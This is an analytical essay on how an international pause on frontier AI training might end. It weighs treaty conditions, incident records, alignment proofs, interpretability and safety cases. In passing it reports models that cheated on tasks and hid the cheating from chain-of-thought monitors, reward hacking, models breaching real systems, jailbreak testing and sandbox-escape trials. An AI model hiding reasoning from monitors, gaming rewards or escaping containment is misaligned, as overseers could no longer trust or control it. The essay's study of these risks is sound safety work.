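# How a pause on frontier AI would end: conditions, steps and safeguards for resuming training

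## What it means to end a pause on frontier AI

A pause on frontier AI is a binding or voluntary stop on training AI systems beyond a stated limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. People call for a pause because they believe developers are making these systems more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control them. Most advocates do not want the pause to be permanent, so someone must eventually decide that training may resume.

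If governments lift the limits too early, developers will resume building systems that nobody can yet make safe, and the pause will only have delayed the danger. Waiting too long would deprive people of medical, scientific and economic gains from better AI, and the pause may collapse before anyone decides to end it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that national leaders may have to weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds despite an agreement against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building the dangerous system themselves.

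How a pause would end also matters before it begins, because states will probably prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. Yet Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that writers on the subject have naturally concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how the parties would loosen or end them. Finke reports that some people see this gap as a barrier to reaching any agreement. A few authors want no ending, and Finke cites Anthony Aguirre's view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability.

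### What the limits measure

A developer trains a model by running a huge number of small calculations on specialised chips, and each round of calculation adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, and 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

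A compute cap is a legal upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. A cap is practical because inspectors can find and count the thousands of expensive chips that frontier training needs, whereas nobody can reliably predict at what point a model will become dangerous. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so models keep improving under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

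A cap is therefore only a proxy for danger, which is much of the reason ending a pause is difficult. Finke suggests that a rule aimed directly at dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, might not need a condition for lifting it, because it would never restrict a harmless system. But Finke concedes that nobody has a definition of such abilities that would withstand developers' attempts to get around it. As long as the law limits the number of computing operations instead, somebody has to judge when a given number has become safe.

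### Five ways a pause can end

In Finke's terms, meeting a *relaxation condition* raises the limit, and meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement. Limits can also disappear without either condition being met, so there are five endings to distinguish.

A pause can be relaxed in steps. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and after three years the parties agree that developers can reliably monitor models of that size. They raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP and keep the inspectors, the chip registers and the ban on training above the new cap. Finke expects a series of such increases, and notes that a high enough cap is effectively no cap.

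A pause can end because its goal is met, in which case the parties declare that the danger has passed and dissolve the agreement. Real examples are scarce. Finke reviewed eight treaties or families of treaties, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that names criteria that would end it once met. A hypothetical example is a treaty that dissolves once its members certify a tested method of keeping highly capable AI systems under control. International law would allow this, since Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent.

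New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is an example of limits that lapse on a set date. The treaty was to last ten years, with an extension of no more than five. The two governments used the extension, and Russia suspended its participation before the time ran out. The treaty has since expired, and its expiry did not depend on nuclear weapons becoming any less dangerous.

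Withdrawal means that one party leaves while the agreement continues for the others. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003, and the treaty stayed in force for its other members, many of which still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. Withdrawal has a greater effect when an agreement depends on only two parties. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty ended because Russia was the only other party. A pause that depended on the United States and China would be similarly vulnerable, however many smaller countries signed it.

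An agreement can also collapse through violation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty for an unlimited period. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. The American step was legally a withdrawal, so the line between withdrawal and collapse is not sharp. Collapse differs in its cause, which is that one side stops believing the other is complying and the limits lose their purpose for both.

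Relaxation and termination can depend on how safe AI has become, whereas the other endings can all happen while the original danger is as great as ever. It follows, as Finke advises, that drafters should make the agreement more likely to end because it has served its purpose and less likely to end because a signatory wants to leave before then.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2025 they published the full text of a model treaty with commentary. The treaty targets artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended and that no one could correct it. Preventing this is an unsolved problem called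 alignment.

The draft bans any training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 FLOP has no requirements. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a developer in the middle range must report the code, data and expected compute to an international technical body, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and the technical body can halt the run if it finds something alarming. The draft also bans post-training, meaning further training of an already finished model, above 10^23 FLOP.

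These limits are severe. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. The cap is therefore less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was already more than two years old when the draft appeared. People could keep using existing models, but the draft would prevent the next generation from being trained.

Enforcement would rely mainly on controlling hardware. States would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 of these Nvidia AI chips cost around $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities, and would track new chips from the factory onwards. The draft also restricts research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make verification harder, but allows narrower uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research,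 but they think a cap alone would fail. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink by a factor of three every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

Scher and colleagues write of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades" because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough, and that an agreement built for a long halt still lets leaders settle on a shorter one later. AI systems might soon do alignment research themselves and finish it quickly, but Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough for the work, more capable ones carry more of the risk the pause is meant to avoid, and a misaligned system may not help honestly. These arguments support leaving the length of the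 pause open, though they don't prove that decades are necessary.

The draft's commentary offers a tentative list of conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research with "a years-long track record" of solving the problems it takes on
- a settled consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- firm controls against the misuse and spread of dangerous systems
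- an AI development project under worldwide monitoring that "proceeds with due caution"

Leaders might want to add progress on unemployment, concentration of power and instability between states. Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate, and the list does not specify, for example, how many years make a track record or whose consensus counts.

The list also has no legal force, even within the draft. MIRI's article-by-article summary includes no condition for lifting the limits, and Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Formally, the Executive Council can end the limits by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. The technical body may adjust the compute thresholds, but the Council can veto the change. In effect, the pause ends when the United States and China both decide to end it, for whatever reasons they choose.

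The draft's withdrawal terms differ from those of the older treaties. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would lose its say in the agreement but remain subject to its central prohibition, facing sanctions, and in the extreme a military strike, if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for such terms and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

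### Two shorter exit wordings

Two public appeals cover the end of a pause much more briefly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, but they could pass without anyone learning more about safety, and the words "at least" leave open what should happen then.

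The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets conditions instead of an end date. Its tens of thousands of signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", together with "strong public buy-in". This ties the end of the ban to safety, which is what people care about. But the statement does not specify who would establish that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough, so two governments could both accept the wording and still disagree for years about whether the conditions had been met. The MIRI draft turns the call for a ban into treaty text, but its own conditions are hardly more exact. So far, no proposed ending is both easy to check and tied to the danger, and any test for a good condition has to address this.

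### Where things stand in December 2026

No international pause exists. The two governments that would have to lead one, the United States and China, are discussing AI safety but not a pause. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, the emergency mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

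Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, a word his administration uses for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports the remark and the summit's one specific result, an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two sides did not put this understanding in a written statement. Xi took a milder position and called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a call for cooperation on safety is not an offer to slow down. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced pledges to work together on AI but no major breakthrough.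 Washington had tightened its curbs on Chinese access to AI technology only days before.

Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Some companies have voluntarily paused or delayed training for short periods. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and will extend the delay if safety progress falls short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

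The companies' leaders mostly avoid the word "pause" for what they want from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes to "pace" it instead. He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great. He also believes safe development is possible, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he asks legislators to block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. His proposal therefore contains a pause with a relaxation condition, since developers who reach a threshold must stop until they meet the condition.

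On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the criteria for passing the first should focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman called this a high-level idea and said "the details will matter a lot".

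## What a good condition for resuming must do

Earlier proposals failed to combine two qualities, a link to the danger and ease of checking. Finke makes both of them tests for a relaxation condition, adds two more tests, and grades seven types of condition against all four.

### The four tests

An accurate condition is met once the risks behind the pause are under control, and not before. This is hard partly because governments may join for different reasons. Suppose the United States joined for fear of losing control of AI, and China for fear of mass unemployment. A proven method of controlling AI would address the American concern but not the Chinese one. Finke also wants a condition to stay accurate under pressure, since companies will try to satisfy its wording regardless of its purpose, and other groups may try to keep the limits after the danger has passed.

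Verifiability means that all parties can tell whether the condition holds. This requires clear wording and evidence that every party trusts. "No AI system escaped from its developer's computers this year" is clear enough, but the developer keeps the records, and other parties may not trust them. Other writers often use the word differently. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying with an agreement. Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips, but a count won't show whether an alignment method works. Finke expects the two kinds of checking to have little in common.

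Preservation of sovereignty refers to how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind. Finke thinks this freedom matters especially for AI, because governments will probably revise their views of its risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. A state that sees no lawful way out is more likely to break the agreement.

Precedent is the record of similar conditions in earlier treaties. Governments may trust a type of condition that has worked before and avoid one that has failed.

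The more accurately a condition tracks danger, the harder it usually is to verify. How dangerous a model is depends on how well its developers understand it and how well society could withstand the harm it might do, and both are matters of judgment. Facts that are easy to verify, such as today's date, have little to do with either. If the condition were "developers can reliably control models trained with 10^25 FLOP", two teams of experts could study the same model and disagree about whether it had been met. They would mostly agree if drafters replaced it with "a model of that size passes these 500 tests", but developers could then train their models to pass those tests, and governments would learn less about the danger from a pass.

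### Seven types of condition

Finke's grades are as follows.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
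| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A condition to be specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, and many treaties have had one. But the pause would then end on schedule regardless of how much anyone had learned about safety. Developers who expect it to end can also spend the final months preparing to train much larger models, so the pause might end with a sudden jump in scale.

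Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that lowers the risk from AI, including safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or economic upheaval. It is the only type of condition that Finke rates High on accuracy, because it measures what people want the pause to achieve. Finke rates it Medium on verifiability because nobody yet has a good way to determine how much is enough, and Low on precedent because none of the treaties Finke reviewed ends on such a condition.

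Withdrawal after extraordinary events is the only condition rated Low for verifiability. Under such a clause, a state may leave if it declares that unusual events threaten its vital interests, and other states may reject its reasons, as many did with North Korea. States like the clause because it protects their sovereignty, but it lets them leave even when the danger has not decreased.

Finke rates even an agreement with no condition for relaxing its limits Medium for accuracy, because all the parties could still agree to end it, and presumably would only if the risk had fallen. The rating is no higher because the limits might outlast the danger.

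A global AI project would replace competing companies with a single effort under international control. Governments could easily see whether it existed. But it might become more powerful than any of its member states, and few governments would want to create such a body.

The last type postpones the decision about what condition must be met before training resumes. Governments took a similar approach to the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the condition for lifting them. By the time the parties set that condition, they would have seen how safety research fares under the limits. Finke doesn't grade this type for accuracy or verifiability, since both depend on what the parties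 eventually write. Finke's recommended agreement still relies on it, combined with a five-year time limit.

No type scores High on both accuracy and verifiability. The grades are the qualitative judgment of one author, Finke, who explains most of them but does not define the difference between Medium and Low. The paper is also inconsistent about the precedent for having no relaxation condition, which is low in the text but Medium in the table.

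### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on a scenario in which China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft, and some countries outside the agreement have a much smaller but real ability to build frontier AI. In the scenario, the United States leads China by about seven months, though *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause, puts the follower six months behind. The parties to the agreement fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and they expect AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth.

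Finke also assumes that no party can switch off another's chips. Some researchers have proposed hardware that would allow this, with each party holding a key to the others' AI infrastructure. Without it, a state that breaks the agreement risks little except its reputation, so the agreement must not make any state feel trapped. With such keys, cheating would be harder and drafters could worry less about sovereignty. Verifiability might then move up to second place, and a global AI project would look more attractive because the loss of sovereignty it involves would matter less.

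Finke thinks a longer American lead would also allow trading some verifiability and precedent for more accuracy, as long as the United States cared most about reducing the risk. Finke does not explain why, but a country that is far ahead probably has more time to argue over whether a condition has been met.

The most important assumption may be how much governments fear AI. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments that held such beliefs later accepted international inspections of their nuclear sites, which they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive. By the same logic, the more governments fear AI, the less weight they would give to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

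A rough calculation shows how the weighting of the four tests changes the result. Finke attaches no numbers to the grades, so I count Low as 0 points, Medium as 1 and High as 2. Following Finke's ranking, I then multiply the points for accuracy by 4, sovereignty by 3, verifiability by 2 and precedent by 1. Progress in preparedness comes first with 13 points out of 20, followed by the absence of incidents with 11 and a fixed time limit with 9. If all four tests count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 5 points out of 8, and preparedness gets 4. The weights are arbitrary, but the results suggest that governments with only a mild fear of AI would tend to settle for a fixed time limit.

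Finke defends the assumption by arguing that states willing to negotiate such an agreement would probably share the strong fear. That is plausible, but Scher and colleagues point out that some may support a halt without being worried about misaligned AI, for example to prevent mass unemployment. They also judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

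### Two years without a serious incident

Requiring an absence of incidents does well in both calculations. One version would have a treaty raise the cap after two years without a serious AI incident anywhere in the world. People would still be using existing AI systems during the pause, and Finke argues that any harm from them would be a reason to keep the limits.

The High rating for verifiability depends on what "serious" means. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository's count of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, more than one a day. If all of them counted as serious, two years would never pass without one. The Repository attributed 211 of these to malicious actors, and it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer.

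Real cases are just as hard to classify. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One government could call these incidents serious because the victims were real, while another could dismiss them as accidents in testing. In both cases the public learned of the AI's role from its developer, so the treaty would depend on companies reporting incidents that could delay their own return to training. Medium seems fairer than High, unless the treaty defines a serious incident by something countable, such as deaths or financial losses.

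Accuracy is the bigger problem. Finke concedes that a quiet period under the limits is only weak evidence that training would be safe without them. Suppose governments think it equally likely that developers could or could not control much larger models. Suppose also that the chance of two years without an incident is 90% if developers could control them and 80% if they could not, since models under the cap are too weak to do great harm in either case. Two quiet years should then raise the governments' confidence from 50% to only about 53%, while an incident should lower it to about 33%.

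With these invented but reasonable numbers, governments learn much more from an incident than from the absence of one. Finke's grade of Medium for accuracy therefore looks generous, and more so because someone who opposed relaxation could cause an incident on purpose. The other two grades are easier to defend. Medium is reasonable for sovereignty because an incident in one country would restart the clock for all the others, but no single state would have a veto. None of the treaties that Finke reviewed has a comparable condition, which supports the remaining grade.

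The two-year rule would still be useful as a minimum requirement. A serious incident last month would be a good reason not to raise the cap today, even though two years without one would not be enough reason to raise it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the limits cannot rise without it, and sufficient if the limits rise once the parties meet it. Good eyesight, for example, is necessary for a driving licence but not sufficient, because the driver must also pass a driving test.

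If an agreement contains only necessary conditions, the parties can meet all of them and still be unable to resume training, since any government can ask for something more. With a badly chosen sufficient condition, the limits would end while the danger remained. States that want a plausible way to end the pause need a sufficient condition, but it is much harder to write than a necessary one. Finke describes several possible conditions based on safety research and says that none is enough alone. Finke also calls the global AI project one of the "necessary conditions" in the MIRI draft, but Scher and colleagues wrote only that the conditions "may include" it.

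AI companies have already written rules about when they must stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine contain conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach a "High" level of capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

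These are necessary conditions. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't supply a sufficient one, because it doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

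Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards would make it safe. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and it admits that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. An argument can take account of everything that matters about a model, but people have to judge whether it succeeds, so accuracy and verifiability conflict here too. Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge these arguments.

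In company practice, the safety case comes closest to a sufficient condition. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. But OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient for that model and the access it will have.

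A favourable review may be enough for OpenAI to take the next step with one model, but governments raising a compute cap would have to decide whether every developer may train at the new size, including those with much weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards alone. It says the danger to society depends on all developers, and that those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Finke encourages companies to develop their necessary conditions into sufficient ones that an international agreement could use. Those conditions would have to cover even the least careful developer allowed to train under the new cap.

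## Alignment and interpretability results as conditions

An obvious condition for resuming training is that researchers have learned how to control AI. The evidence would have to come mainly from alignment and interpretability research.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, divides the problem into goal alignment and value alignment, according to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*. Goal alignment means that a system correctly carries out its instructions. Value alignment means that it keeps to principles compatible with human interests, even when a situation is new, ambiguous or hostile. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to repair a program that fails its tests. If the system just deletes the tests, it has failed at goal alignment. If it repairs the program with code stolen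 from another company, it has done what the programmer asked but failed at value alignment.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike those in its training. With good interpretability tools, inspectors could look for dangerous aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

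Neither field is close to finished, so drafters would have to choose some intermediate result and decide that it is good enough.

### A record of solved problems

The first condition on the MIRI draft's list is a years-long record of solved alignment problems. To make this a usable test, drafters would have to name the problems in advance, because otherwise researchers could take credit for whichever ones turned out to be easy. Drafters might list twenty known failures of current models, let researchers propose fixes, and have an independent laboratory check two years later whether each fix still works on newly trained models.

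The delay matters because a bad fix can look like a good one at first. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that reasoning models often openly stated plans to cheat on a task in their chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write in ordinary language before answering. When OpenAI trained a model by penalising such thoughts, the model stopped mentioning the cheating, but most of it continued. Anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have concluded that the fix had worked.

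A good track record would show that researchers can tell real solutions from apparent ones. It is probably many years away, because it can only begin once some fixes hold, and two obvious problems for the list are still unsolved. One is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce something its developer tried to prevent. The other is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a loophole in the task. Scher and colleagues regard both as far easier than aligning superintelligence, but developers had solved neither when the draft appeared in 2025. Reward hacking was still the first problem OpenAI addressed in the training guidelines it published in September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

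### Mathematical proof

A proof would be stronger evidence than any record. Finke gives the example of *Provably safe systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. In their scheme, researchers use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned. They then write the safety requirements in a formal language and attach a proof that the algorithm meets them. A computer checks the proof before anyone runs the program.

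Such a condition would be unusually easy to verify, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes years. American and Chinese inspectors could each run their own checker and would not need to trust the developer. The proof might rule out harmful outputs or limit their probability. If the limit were one in a billion per answer, a service that gave a billion answers a day would give at most about one harmful answer a day on average.

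Provable safety looks the furthest off of all the milestones, and the difficulty lies in the steps before the proof. A mathematician can work with a requirement like "This program never sends data to another computer", but not with "This system never helps anyone build a biological weapon", because whether a paragraph of chemistry helps depends on who reads it and what they already know. Nobody can yet extract a complete algorithm from a large language model either. Finke would also want the proof to cover systems useful enough to bring a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI, since a proof about a toy system would not justify lifting a cap. *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, surveys a wider range of approaches, but Finke notes that many developers treat provable safety as intractable.

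Even if the method worked, a proof about a particular network would need that network's weights, which exist only after training. So governments would have to allow the larger training run first, under strict containment, and require the proof before anyone used the trained model.

### Resistance to paid attackers

A developer can also pay people to attack a model and count how often they succeed. Finke describes a 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which well-paid testers had a fixed time to find an input that would make a protected model produce harmful content on ten test cases. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total. None got harmful answers on all ten, though they succeeded in many individual cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the protections on all ten within five days.

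The private test gave little assurance. If attackers fail for 3,000 hours, and each hour is equally likely to bring a success, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one success per 1,000 hours. A popular model might face 100,000 hours of hostile effort in a month, so the test result is compatible with up to 100 complete breaches a month. The number could be higher if public attackers are more skilled or inventive than the paid ones.

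Finke imagines a condition that would be met when a system above some level of capability produces no harmful output in such a test. Governments could write this into a treaty now. They would have to agree on the number of hours, the testers' pay and what counts as a failure, and each could send its own testers. The result would depend heavily on the pass mark, since the 2025 system passed if failure meant ten harmful answers out of ten but failed if it meant one.

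Passing the test would show that a model resists people who want to misuse it, but the model could still have dangerous aims of its own. The testers look for inputs that make the model obey them, and a model with hidden goals could refuse all their requests.

### Explaining every output

The danger from hidden goals is the main reason to want an interpretability milestone. Many interpretability researchers look for *features*, the distinct concepts a model uses in its computation. One pattern of activity inside a model might correspond to a French word, and another to a security flaw in code. Finke draws on essays by Chris Olah and by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who suggest that researchers could list all of a model's features and work out when each one arises. If the list also explained the model's outputs, inspectors could search it for signs of deception. Under Finke's version of the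 condition, researchers must be able to explain a capable model's outputs with an exhaustive set of intelligible features.

To measure this, researchers could replace the model's internal activity with a reconstruction built only from the listed features, and see how often the outputs stay the same. Even with a score of 99%, the unexplained 1% could easily include sabotage of the developer's work that the model would commit in only one situation out of a million. Most of the condition's value therefore depends on the list being exhaustive, which is also most of what makes the condition hard to meet.

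According to Finke, nobody has agreed on a version precise enough for a treaty, even though most interpretability researchers work on features. Existing tools are more limited. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers that inspect internal activity as the model produces each token, a short piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These classifiers find patterns that someone has thought to look for, whereas an exhaustive list of features would also reveal those that nobody had thought of.

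The chain of thought has served as an easy substitute because it lets people read some of a model's reasoning, but this evidence is getting worse. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits and stay below them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

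Under this proposal, AI developers could pass a shared limit only after progress in monitoring. The proposal is still far from a usable test. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that it doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

### A safety case for the next training run

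Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, where they support decisions to deploy a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. It calls for developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

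The guidelines indicate what evidence such a case would contain. Developers would clean the training tasks so that models gain nothing from reward hacking. They would attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models work, and keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions. A live monitor would pause the run if it detected a serious problem, The Indian Express reports. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

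A successful case would support only the claim that the model will not do serious harm during this training run. The guidelines do not cover later use of the model. Because the claim is narrow, a developer can argue for it while alignment is still unsolved. OpenAI wrote in November that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during the research phase and therefore depends heavily on security and sandboxing. It also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

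Safety cases are closer to being used in practice than the other milestones, and by November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced them. But its guidelines name the developer's own managers as the reviewers. The company's best test of its containment is also limited, because the next model may be better at escaping than the models used in the test.

### From permitted systems to forbidden ones

The same difficulty affects every milestone so far. During a pause, researchers can gather evidence only from systems that the rules allow, while governments have to decide about systems that the rules forbid. The argument that connects the two has this form:

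1. Safety methods work on permitted systems.
2. Permitted systems resemble the forbidden ones in the ways that matter to those methods.
3. Therefore the methods will work on the forbidden systems.

OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security).

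Researchers can check with ordinary experiments whether a method works on permitted systems. It is much harder to check whether larger systems would resemble them. There are reasons to believe they would, at least for small increases in scale. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would probably use the same kind of network as one trained with 10^24, learn from similar data and go through the same stages of training. Developers also use smaller models to forecast some properties of larger ones quite well, including how accurately the larger models will predict text.

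But their forecasts of specific abilities have been poor. OpenAI tracks its models' progress with log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gave to each token that came next. Lower scores are better. According to The Free Press Journal, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. It had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, which began to answer long-standing questions one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, moving from 0.91 to 0.76 raised the typical probability given to the correct token from about 40% to 47%, which would have given no reason to expect new mathematics.

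Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, and acknowledges that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This matters for a safety case based on containment, because a sandbox that held every model above 0.8 could fail against a slightly better model that had become good at breaking into computers.

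Drafters also cannot rely on a single number to establish that two systems resemble each other, because two systems can match closely on one measure while one of them is far more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models.

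Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally, because they expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, when people could no longer recover from a failure. Good behaviour from a model too weak to take control of its developer's computers cannot show what the model would do if it could. Similarly, if an employee has never had access to the company's bank account, their honest record is weak evidence that they can be trusted with the password.

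A case from July 2026 gives some support to each side. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial by the company's staff of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It found that improving on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use.

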